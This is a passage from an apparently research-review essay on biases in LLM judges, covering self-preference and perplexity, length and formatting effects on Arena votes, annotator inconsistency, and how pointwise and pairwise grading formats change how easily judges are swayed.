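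The resemblance is weaker evidence of a shared process than it looks. Marioriyad and colleagues prompted the judge to give its choice first and its reason second. An LLM writes its output in order, so the written reason could not have guided the choice. Asking for the reason first would be a fairer test of whether the judge's stated reasoning leaves out what influenced its choice.

Judges do mention some cues, especially those that sound like good qualities. In the study of "not X, but Y", one answer said Messi's World Cup title was not only about winning, though nothing in the context had suggested that it was. The judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

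Hidden influences are easier to detect in LLM judges than in people. A researcher can show an LLM judge the same pair of answers again with the labels swapped, and the judge will have no memory of the first time. A person who had just compared the answers would recognise them, so researchers usually have to compare different groups of people. This can show that a label mattered on average, but not which verdicts it changed.

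## Studies of predictable text and self-preference in LLM judges

Smooth wording is harder to isolate in an experiment than a label or padding, because it runs through a whole answer. Its influence on people may come from processing fluency, the ease with which they take in a text. An LLM may not feel this ease, but it calculates how likely each token is to come next, so researchers can measure how predictable a text is to the model that judges it. Some researchers think LLM judges favour predictable text, and that this is why many overrate their own answers, a bias known as self-preference.

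### How perplexity measures predictability

Perplexity combines the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens that actually appeared:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | everything before it) )

N is the number of tokens. Suppose an answer has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, and its fourth root is about 0.32. The perplexity is the reciprocal of that root, about 3.2. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens. If the last token had a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1, the perplexity would fall to about 1.8.

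Text can have low perplexity because its phrasing is common or because the model has learned the fact it states, as when "Paris" follows "the capital of France is". A judge's preference for low-perplexity answers may therefore come from having learned which answers are right. Short texts also tend to have higher perplexity, because the first few tokens of a text are hard to predict. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that a one-word story, "Silence", had a perplexity of nearly 500 when they scored it without its prompt.

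### Arena votes and the familiarity explanation

According to *Play Favorites* (2025), a 2024 study by Stureborg and colleagues found that LLM judges give higher scores to low-perplexity text. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri tested whether this could explain self-preference. They used 33,000 Arena conversations in which people had compared two models' answers, and had eight of those models judge the pairs in both orders.

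GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues use this gap of 52 percentage points as their measure of self-preference, and GPT-4's was the largest of the eight models.

The measure treats the votes as correct, which can make an unbiased judge look biased when one model is much stronger than its rivals. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. If its answer was actually better in 95% of them and voters got 8% of pairs wrong, they would vote against GPT-4 about 12% of the time, as they did, but most of those votes would be mistakes. A perfect judge would then agree with 99.5% of the votes for GPT-4 and 38% of the votes against it, a gap of 62 points. The 95% and 8% are invented for illustration.

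To test the familiarity explanation, Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers into bins by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Within each bin, they compared how often the judge chose the first answer with how often people did. They could not get perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they used the other six models. In four of these, the model's verdicts depended more strongly on perplexity than people's votes did. The same was true of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they tested afterwards.

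They then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that didn't. At a given difference in perplexity, the same four models chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. For all six models, their own answers were also more predictable on average. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that LLM judges prefer familiar text, regardless of who wrote it, and that self-preference results from this.

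The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. GPT-4 had the largest self-preference, but there were no perplexity data for it. One of the four models that relied heavily on perplexity, oasst-pythia-12b, had a slightly negative self-preference score, which is unexpected if one causes the other. The comparison with people is also hard to interpret. If predictable answers tend to be better, a judge that is more consistent than Arena voters will seem to rely more on perplexity, even if it judges only quality. In the scoring model, such a judge would have a larger a, not a larger b.

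Another possible explanation, which Wataoka and colleagues suggest, is that advanced models favour answers that follow their own policies. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 began by saying that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. The voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. If the explanation is right, GPT-4 and the voter were applying different standards, and familiar wording need not have played a part.

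### Judges and their relatives

A better way to separate bias from quality is to show the same answers to different judges. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this with four model families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Each judge graded answers from its own family, but never its own answers. Qwen's answers earned 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. All four families' answers got more support from their own family's judge, by an average of 6.7 percentage points. The quality of the answers can't explain this gap, because every judge saw the same ones.

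Judges gave the tokens in their own family's answers a typical probability of about 0.5 (a perplexity of about 2), compared with 0.25 (a perplexity of about 4) for other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to a regression that already included quality and length, the effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%.

This is the best support here for the familiarity explanation, but it is a correlation. Models in one family probably learn from similar data, which could give them similar phrasing and similar standards for judging answers. Awuni and colleagues accept that a common cause is possible and call for an experiment that varies predictability while holding quality fixed.

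### Self-preference on criteria a program can check

If familiarity explained all of self-preference, the bias would disappear when a judge's own answers and other models' answers were equally predictable. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) came close to testing this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve LLMs answered requests and then judged, one criterion at a time, whether each answer met a rubric. A program could check the verdicts on IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and on LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems with automatic tests. For the third test set, HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, the standard was a majority vote of five LLM judges.

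The researchers measured how often a judge passed an answer on a criterion the answer had failed. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs on 38% of the tests they failed, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models' programs, a ratio of 20.

A model that programs well may make subtle mistakes that are harder to catch. But when Pombal and colleagues compared programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 for all but the easiest programs. A model that misreads a problem while writing a program may also misread it the same way while judging, which would produce self-preference even if the model never favored familiar text.

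For the nine judges with downloadable weights, Pombal and colleagues sorted all the answers by how predictable they were to the judge. They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer. These are the combined ratios:

| Test set | Most predictable quarter of answers | Own answers the judge recognised | Own answers it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
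| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |

If familiarity explained all of the self-preference, the values in the first column should be close to 1. The value is close to 1 for IFEval (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03) and nearly so for HealthBench. Only the programming problems show a substantial bias, and that estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). A quarter of all answers also covers a wide range of predictability, so a judge's own answers could still have been more predictable than the others in the same quarter. The less predictable quarters help little because they contain few of the judges' own answers.

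The columns on recognition suggest that judges are more lenient when they know an answer is theirs. On LiveCodeBench, when judges didn't recognise their own programs, they were harder on them than on others' programs. But a judge might also claim a program because it looks correct and pass it for the same reason, so recognition may result from the favourable judgment rather than cause it. The ratio also varied with length. For all twelve judges on LiveCodeBench, it was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of their own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter.

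### Telling a judge that the work is its own

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated authorship from wording by having ten LLMs each make 30 selections of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 sentences. The same LLMs then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

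When judges did not know who had made a selection, most gave higher average scores to their own selections. This preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. They take this as evidence that familiarity does not explain self-preference, since a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But every sentence came from the same list, so a judge's own selections were not worded more like its own writing than the others were. Self-preference should therefore disappear here even if judges favour familiar wording, so the result is mainly evidence against a preference for familiar ideas.

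Labeling a selection "your own selection" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its average score by 0.43 points, no matter who had made it. The text was the same under both labels, so perplexity can't explain the difference. When judges graded research proposals, the same labels raised ratings of novelty but lowered ratings of feasibility, which suggests that labels change what a judge expects rather than simply raising every score.

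However, hiding authorship may do little to reduce self-preference in practice. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that LLM judges of medical answers ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did. This self-preference fell by about 8% when the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, although they had expected it to increase.

Some of what researchers measure as self-preference may also be error. Chae and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing answers to hard questions. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will often choose wrongly, and when the wrong answer is its own, the mistake looks like favouritism. If so, making quality easier to evaluate would reduce measured self-preference, even if familiar wording had no influence.

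### English answers at equal perplexity

Many LLM judges prefer answers in English, which is also usually the easiest language for models to predict. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether perplexity, a measure of how hard text is for a model to predict, explained this preference. Their judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. The researchers told the judges to ignore the language.

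An answer can seem unpredictable just because the judge model would have phrased it differently. To control for this, the researchers collected the judge's own reply to each question and had GPT-4.1 insert the right or wrong answer into a reply of the same style. They calculated perplexity only over the tokens that stated the answer.

For M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for judging in many languages, the correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge favoured an English answer more strongly over a Chinese alternative than over another English one. Including information about language improved predictions of the judge's preferences most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

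These results make it unlikely that perplexity fully explains the language bias. Zhou and colleagues caution that their perplexity measurements may be noisy, which would make perplexity look less important and language more important. They also removed most differences in phrasing, which are the main concern of processing fluency. The remaining differences in perplexity largely reflect how strongly the model expected a particular answer. A judge that knows the subject should find correct answers more predictable and prefer them, so even the modest correlation partly reflects competence.

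### Whether training and people favour predictable stories

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested LLM judges on short stories, which have no correct answer. They followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. At each stage, the model wrote stories and judged pairs written by the other family.

Training made the models' own writing more predictable, but hardly changed how they judged stories. Zephyr's stories became about 24% less surprising per token, as measured by a model from the other family. With length held fixed, the untrained OLMo-2 model chose the more predictable story about 2 percentage points more often for an average pair. The fully trained Zephyr model favored the less predictable story by about the same amount, though not reliably. The study used only ten story prompts, so it can't rule out a modest effect of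 training, but it gives some reason to doubt that LLM judges in general strongly prefer predictable text.

The question the judge was asked mattered far more. When asked which text was more creative, one partly trained Zephyr model chose a story with its words scrambled over the original in 87% of pairs, but when asked which was better, it chose the original in 88%. Scrambled text is extremely unpredictable, so the model did not consistently favor either high or low perplexity.

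People may favour predictable text too. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that found a "typicality bias" towards familiar text in the human preference data used for training. They also rated eight pairs of stories without knowing which was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. The sample is tiny, with only two raters, and some of the less predictable stories contained contradictions, which gave the raters good reason to dislike them. In the Arena data, people's votes depended less on perplexity than most of the judges' verdicts did. But Wataoka and colleagues used each judge's own perplexity, and there is no reason to expect a Vicuna model's predictions to match what an Arena voter finds familiar.

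People also come to like things because they have encountered them before, a related tendency called the mere exposure effect. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) links this effect to the pleasant feeling of processing something easily. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports a similar pattern in ten reward models that scored single tokens. All ten gave common words higher scores when the prompt was about "best", and seven did so when it was about "worst". The preference may come from the base models on which the reward models were built. However, a score for one word is weak evidence of how a model grades a whole answer.

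### Perplexity and felt ease compared

Perplexity and processing fluency both reflect experience, and both depend on the reader. They differ in other ways that matter for grading:

| | Processing fluency in people | Perplexity in LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A feeling | A statistic calculated from a model's predictions |
| What changes it | Print, handwriting, repetition, wording and prior knowledge | Wording, language, repetition and what the model has learned |
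| How it could affect a verdict | The reader takes ease as a sign of truth or quality | The judge may or may not use information about how surprising the text was |
| What happens when the cause is obvious | The reader may discount the feeling | The statistic stays the same, but the verdict could change |

The third row is the most important. An LLM predicts the next token throughout a text, but a researcher calculates the perplexity afterwards, and the judge's instructions don't include it. The model's internal calculations could still retain some information about how predictable the text was, and this could affect the verdict, but a correlation between perplexity and verdicts doesn't show that it does.

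Two of Walsh and Ivan's edits, described earlier, suggest that a judge can ignore predictability. Garbling the spelling barely lowered scores, though it must have made the answers far less predictable. Adding a second copy of an answer did lower scores, even though it should have reduced the average perplexity, because a model can easily predict text it has just seen. A judge that gives an overall impression might react differently. Since repetition tends to make statements seem truer to people, duplicating answers could also test whether people and LLMs respond to familiarity in the same way.

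### An experiment that could show a shared process

A direct test would start with two versions of an answer that have the same meaning, length and quality but differ in predictability. If judges prefer the more predictable version, the experimenter could tell them why that version is easy to process, for example that an editing program had replaced unusual phrases with common ones. If LLM judges discount ease when they know its source, as people sometimes do, the explanation should reduce their preference.

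An LLM judge might instead take the explanation as a hint to mark down the edited answer. To check for this, the experimenter could attach the same explanation to one of two equally predictable answers. A judge that follows the hint should still mark down the answer with the explanation, while a judge that discounts ease should change its verdict little, because there is no extra ease to discount. Human graders would need to see the same pairs and explanations.

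Even the first step, building such material, is difficult. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build it from one model's stories, and the eight pairs they rated came from that attempt. They first asked the model for improbable stories, but these were no less predictable than its usual ones. They then raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. This made the stories less predictable but damaged some of them. In one, a river on a map had both "not existed for centuries" and only just gone missing. Finally, they paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, but two of the four less predictable ones they read had serious breaks in logic. They never showed these pairs to an LLM judge, because a preference for the predictable story could simply have been good judgment.

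Using two judges from different model families might avoid this problem. The experimenter would look for pairs in which the first version is more predictable to one judge and the second is more predictable to the other. If each judge prefers the version that is more predictable to it, a difference in quality can't explain both preferences. But such pairs may be scarce. When Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much more familiar each story had become to a model through training, the two families' results correlated at 0.68 for OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 for Zephyr's.

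## Statistical comparisons of human and model verdicts

Researchers can study cues in existing votes without constructing pairs of answers. Arena has collected millions of votes on answers that differ in length, formatting and ease of reading. A regression can estimate how strongly each feature is associated with winning, and the same method works on the verdicts of LLM judges. The drawback is that these answers can also differ in quality.

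### A Bradley-Terry model with cues

In the plain Bradley-Terry model, the chance that one chatbot beats another depends only on their strengths, s. To estimate the influence of a cue, researchers add a term for it:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + b × z)))

Here z is how much more of the cue there is in A's answer than in B's, and b is the cue's weight. With several cues, each gets its own z and b, and a computer finds the strengths and weights that best fit the votes. The difference in strength takes the place of a × quality in the scoring model. But a chatbot's strength is an average over many requests, so it can't capture the quality of a particular answer.

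LMSYS introduced this adjustment on Arena in August 2024 under the name style control. It measured the difference in length as a share of the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and for very little between answers of 500 and 520. It treated the number of lists, headers and bold passages in the same way, and then normalised all four features to make their weights comparable. It fitted the model three times:

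| Terms in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

When two chatbots are equally strong and one answer is longer by one unit on the normalised scale, the longer answer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)), or 56%. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, one unit is a fairly ordinary difference between two answers. With one extra unit of lists instead, the chance is only 51%.

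The second row of the table shows that such weights depend on which other features are in the statistical model. Without length, the weight on lists is more than three times as large, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the weight on lists then includes some of the effect of length. Quality could distort the weight on length in the same way if a chatbot's longer answers tend to be its better ones.

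The adjustment still changes the rankings. With all four terms in the model, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. The leaderboard code it released under its earlier name, LMArena, uses the same basic method, a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms. The weights above come from 2024, however, and don't apply everywhere. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so in August 2025 the company went back to the plain model as the default for search. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long answers take to load.

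In May 2026, Arena added two terms to its statistical model for votes that it collects by turning some one-to-one chats into comparisons. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and chatbots from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. The second effect looks a little like a preference for familiar writing, but a chatbot may also be better at continuing a conversation started by another chatbot from the same company.

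### The 2024 baseline

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *POLYRATING*, fitted a model of this kind to human votes from Arena and to LLM verdicts from the WildBench benchmark. They reported how many rating points each feature was worth on average, given how much the two answers in a pair differed. For scale, about 50 points separated the best chatbot on Arena from the tenth best.

| Feature | People | LLM judges |
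|---|---|---|
| Length | 40.8 | 48.5 |
| Position | 2.7 | 37.5 |
| Readability | 10.8 | −3.9 |
| Repetition | −4.6 | 9.1 |
| Formality | −15.2 | −4.3 |
| Positive sentiment | 7.9 | 0.4 |

On Arena's scale, an answer with a 41-point advantage has about a 56% chance of beating one from an equally strong chatbot, and a 48-point advantage makes that about 57%. The formula printed in the paper implies a different scale, on which both chances would be about 53%.

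LLM judges were more sensitive to length than people were. Doubling an answer's length was worth 76 points with LLM judges on WildBench and 39 with people on Arena. The average effects of length were still similar because paired answers differed less in length on WildBench, where the longer one was typically about 1.6 times as long as the other, compared with about twice as long on Arena.

LLM judges' larger weight on length doesn't show that they give more weight to length relative to quality. The two groups judged different answers to different requests, and Arena votes may be noisier. Noise shrinks the weights on length and quality together, so noisier voters would have a smaller weight on length even if the ratio between the two were the same. But noise can't turn a positive weight into a negative one, so the opposite signs for readability and repetition are harder to explain away than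 the gap for length.

### People and LLMs judging the same pairs

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares human and LLM judgments of the same 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, one trained annotator and twelve LLM judges compared the answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The LLMs saw each pair in both orders.

On average, the LLM judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people chose it in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges chose it more often than people did. The gap varied a great deal:

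| Comparisons | How much more often LLM judges chose the longer answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | 4.7 |
| Naturalness | 6.5 |
| Relevance | 1.4 |
| English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu | 7.5 to 8.9 |
| Yoruba | −0.7 |
| Hindi | −2.8 |
| Overall quality, lengths within 25% of each other | −0.2 |
| Overall quality, one answer at least twice as long | 9.1 |

The Hindi annotators favoured longer answers especially often, which helps explain the negative gap there. When three small judges that often failed to give a usable verdict were excluded, the gaps for Hindi and Yoruba were both positive, at about half a point. Comparisons between languages are uncertain in any case, because there were at most 20 requests per language outside English and annotators used ties very differently. They called 95% of the French pairs equally natural, but only 2.5% of the Hindi ones.

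The overall gap could arise without any bias. If the longer answer is better in 65% of pairs, a judge who is always right will choose it 65% of the time, while one who makes random mistakes on 16% of pairs will choose it 60% of the time. These invented numbers produce rates close to the real averages, though neither judge in the example considers length. Mikhailov and colleagues accept that length and content vary together in their data, so the gap doesn't show the effect of length alone.

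### A study with the opposite result

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, concluded that LLM judges favour length less than people do. They took 5,000 conversations from Arena and 2,780 answers from BigGen Bench, a test set that people had graded with detailed rubrics, and had six LLMs judge the same material. In simplified form, their model is

LLM score = β × human score + γ × cue

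A positive γ means an LLM judge values the cue more than people do. For length, γ was negative for all six judges on both sets. On Arena, it ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The judges also gave less credit than Arena voters did for creative and engaging answers, but more for bold text.

The length result may be partly due to how the statistical model handles noise. In this equation, an LLM's score differs from the human score only because of the cues. To estimate γ, the researchers predicted people's ratings from the LLM's score and the cues together. If the LLM's score is partly random and people tend to like long answers, length will improve the prediction even when it affects the LLM's score exactly as much as it affects people's ratings. The estimated γ for length would then be negative.

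*Play Favorites* worked in the other direction, predicting LLM scores from human scores. LLM judges gave higher scores to longer answers, but this link effectively disappeared once the regression included human scores for the same answers. Random error in the human scores would normally leave some of the link, so its disappearance is fairly good evidence that these judges didn't favour length much more than people did.

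| Source | Did people and LLMs judge the same answers? | LLM judges' preference for length, compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | No | Stronger for a given difference in length |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Yes | Slightly stronger |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Yes | Weaker |
| *Play Favorites* | Yes | About the same |

People and LLM judges both tend to choose longer answers, but it is unclear which group does so more. There is less evidence on formatting, but the result for bold text and a small test in *Judging the Judges* (2026) suggest that LLM judges favor formatting more than people do. In that test, two people preferred the version with Markdown formatting 57% of the time, while four of five LLM judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

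### What fluency can explain

In the data from Dekoninck and colleagues, people favoured readable answers but LLM judges did not, which counts against the idea that ease of reading drives the verdicts of both. People also marked down formal language more than LLM judges did, which fits a preference for easy reading. However, in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, human raters gave slightly higher scores to complex answers, so the evidence that people favour easy reading is mixed.

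Dekoninck and colleagues also used a crude measure of readability, the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends on the length of words and sentences and is poorly suited to code or tables. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared many such measures with human judgments on five sets of texts. LLM ratings matched people best, with average ranks of 2.4 to 3.2, while the best traditional measure had an average rank of 8.6. LLMs can evidently judge fairly well what people find readable, but they may not reward it when they grade.

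LLM judges may reward shorter sentences in some kinds of writing. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an LLM judge scored 120 short stories, and those with shorter sentences got higher scores on most qualities. For engagement, the correlation with sentence length was −0.70. Dekoninck and colleagues reported the opposite, a preference for dense text. Sentence length can't fully explain the judge's preferences, though, because it preferred stories from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 in 19 of 20 pairs, even though sentence length barely differed within those pairs.

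Repetition fits a preference for predictable text somewhat better, because repeated words lower perplexity and the LLM judges favoured them. But the measure of repetition is the share of words in an answer that appear more than once, which includes words like "the" and rises as an answer gets longer. Since repetition and length largely increase together, a small error in how the regression models length could show up as a preference for repetition.

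Length is the biggest problem for the idea that fluency explains both human and LLM verdicts. People and LLM judges agree most clearly in preferring longer answers, yet ease of reading should count against longer answers, as it should with school essays. A judge who takes length as a sign of thoroughness would prefer longer answers however easy or hard they were to read.

Position has no obvious connection with fluency either. In 2024 its effect was 14 times as large on LLM judges as on people, but this no longer holds for every judge. Mikhailov and colleagues scored position bias from −1 (always the second answer) to +1 (always the first). Qwen2.5-7B scored +0.48, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 were all within 0.01 of zero, and GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second answer. Votes on Arena show that people also favour the left-hand answer. Excluding ties and comparisons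 on safety, the annotators in PRIMEAPE preferred the first answer 58% to 64% of the time. PRIMEAPE reports no test of people with the order reversed, so the first answers may simply have been better.

### Unstable human verdicts

All of these comparisons use human verdicts as the standard, but people don't always agree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases. One person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a chatbot replied to "Hello" with an offer of help.

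The second collection, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Inconsistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of requests. They conclude that inconsistency isn't just noise that averages out.

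That conclusion is plausible, but the data could exaggerate it in two ways. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent and have a high average, so part of the 13-point difference may come from ratings clustered near the top of the scale. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close majorities. Consistency also doesn't make a rating correct, since a person can reliably apply a bad standard.

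Rating harm is also a different task from choosing the better of two answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The finding matters most for vague criteria and close pairs, where cues also change the most verdicts. If people's choices partly depend on wording or order, an LLM judge that disagrees with them could be wrong, or it could be avoiding their mistake. PRIMEAPE has one annotator per pair, so it can't show how often a second person, or the same person a week later, would have chosen differently.

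### Inherited from people, or arrived at separately

Developers train most LLMs partly on people's preferences. An LLM judge might therefore favour long answers because human graders did, in which case its agreement with people would be weak evidence of how either judges quality. Alternatively, people and LLMs might both favour long answers because length is easier to judge than quality. Verdicts from finished models are consistent with both explanations.

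Some evidence suggests that LLM judges have more in common with one another than they could have learned from people's grades. In PRIMEAPE, agreement beyond chance was 0.46 among the five best judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.28 between those judges and people. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed. Judges from the same model family agreed barely more than judges from different families (0.30 and 0.29), so model family doesn't seem to explain the agreement. Maia Polo and colleagues also found similar biases across their six judges and suggested that similar training data and methods were responsible.

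These figures somewhat overstate how much human and LLM preferences differ. Random error by a single annotator lowers the measured agreement between people and LLMs. In 57% of the cases where the LLMs unanimously disagreed with the annotator, the annotator saw a tie and the LLMs picked a winner. Reluctance to call ties reflects how judges use the response scale more than which answers they prefer.

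Simple inheritance also does not easily explain why people and LLM judges value some cues in opposite ways. A model that only copied people's taste, for example, should not reward repetition that people dislike. It could still do so if the graders whose preferences were used in training differed from Arena voters, or if training turned a weak human preference for length into a strong preference for anything that accompanies length.

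In PRIMEAPE, the LLM judges' extra preference for length was largest for naturalness and smallest for relevance, while their position bias was weakest for naturalness and strongest for relevance. One general tendency to fall back on whatever is easy to see when quality is hard to assess would not produce this pattern, because reliance on different cues should then rise and fall together.

Comparing a model at different stages of training would be more informative, but there is little such evidence. Maia Polo and colleagues happened to include among their judges Llama 3.1 8B and Selene-1-Mini, a specialised judge built on a Llama model of the same size. Llama's γ for length was −1.61 on Arena and −0.78 on BigGen Bench, while Selene's was −1.17 and −0.44. Training a model to judge may therefore have brought its preference for length closer to people's. But γ also depends on how decisively a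 judge scores, and Llama's developers had already trained it to follow instructions, so it was not a base model.

The evidence from training is equally limited for cues other than length. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that training hardly changed how small models judged predictable stories, and the reward models that favoured common words may have got that preference from their base models.

A better test would give the same pairs to one model before and after each stage of training and fit the same regression each time. A raw base model follows grading instructions poorly, so all its weights would probably be small, and b/a for length would be the useful figure to compare. If b/a rose sharply after training on human preferences, the model probably inherited its preference for length from the graders. If b/a was already high before that stage, the model could have learned the link between length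 and quality from ordinary text, or it could be relying on length because the task is hard.

A judge may favor longer answers because it has learned to prefer length, or because it falls back on length when quality is hard to check. An experimenter could test this by comparing pairs of answers whose quality is easy to check with pairs whose quality is hard to check. A learned preference should affect both kinds of pairs, whereas a fallback should mostly disappear from the easy ones.

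## Experiments that change the format for LLM judges

An LLM judge can grade the same answers pointwise and then pairwise with no memory of the first attempt, so researchers can change the format while keeping the answers fixed. Some researchers who did this found that pairwise grading makes judges easier to mislead, and others found that it makes them more accurate. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which pairs they used and how they treated ties.

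### Adding the same cue in both formats

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families as judges. In pointwise grading, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 7. In pairwise grading, it chose the better of two answers or called a tie. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers combined the two verdicts.

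To test three cues, researchers had an LLM rewrite answers to sound assertive, to use long words and dense, expert-sounding prose, or to be extremely polite and accommodating. The LLM was told not to change any facts or figures, including wrong ones.

The first set of answers came from MT-Bench, a collection of 80 questions answered by six models from 2023 or earlier. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, added a cue to the other answer, and asked again. These are the flip rates, with pointwise grading first in each cell:

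| Judge | Assertive | Dense prose | Very polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5%, 33.3% | 8.0%, 31.0% | 10.5%, 34.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0%, 42.5% | 12.0%, 39.0% | 7.5%, 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.0%, 41.0% | 9.0%, 35.5% | 10.5%, 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.5%, 25.5% | 8.0%, 35.2% | 10.2%, 36.0% |

On average, about 35% of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with 9% of pointwise ones. The three cues had almost the same average effect, which is a little suspicious because there is no obvious reason for politeness and dense prose to be equally persuasive. The model that rewrote the answers, o3-mini, was probably more capable than the models that first wrote them, and it may have made all three versions clearer despite its instructions. A rewrite with no added cue would have shown how much of the effect came from rewriting alone.

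For the second set, the researchers adapted 400 requests from IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. Each request had a question and three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. They told the judges to grade only how well an answer followed the rules. When two answers followed all three rules and one also had a cue, the correct verdict was a tie. Judges gave the two answers identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons.

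### Why pointwise verdicts are hard to flip

A coarse scale could produce these results even if the cue mattered equally in both formats. Suppose a judge forms a precise impression of each answer, and an assertive tone raises that impression by 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. If two answers are otherwise equal and the judge makes no random errors, the assertive one wins every pairwise comparison, with no ties. In pointwise grading, the judge has to round its impression to a whole number, so the two answers get the same score about 90% of the time. Both rates are close to what Tripathi and colleagues found.

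This explanation assumes whole-number scores, but the researchers describe averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, which would rarely produce exact ties. The many ties suggest that they rounded at some stage.

Whole-number scores would also make the MT-Bench verdicts hard to flip. If a judge scores two answers 5 and 6, the weaker answer has to gain two points to win, whether from an assertive tone or a corrected mistake, because gaining one only produces a tie. To interpret the 35% and the 9%, it would help to know how often fixing a real error in the losing answer flips the verdict in each format. If corrections also flipped about four times as many pairwise verdicts as pointwise ones, the cue would probably have about the same relative weight in both formats.

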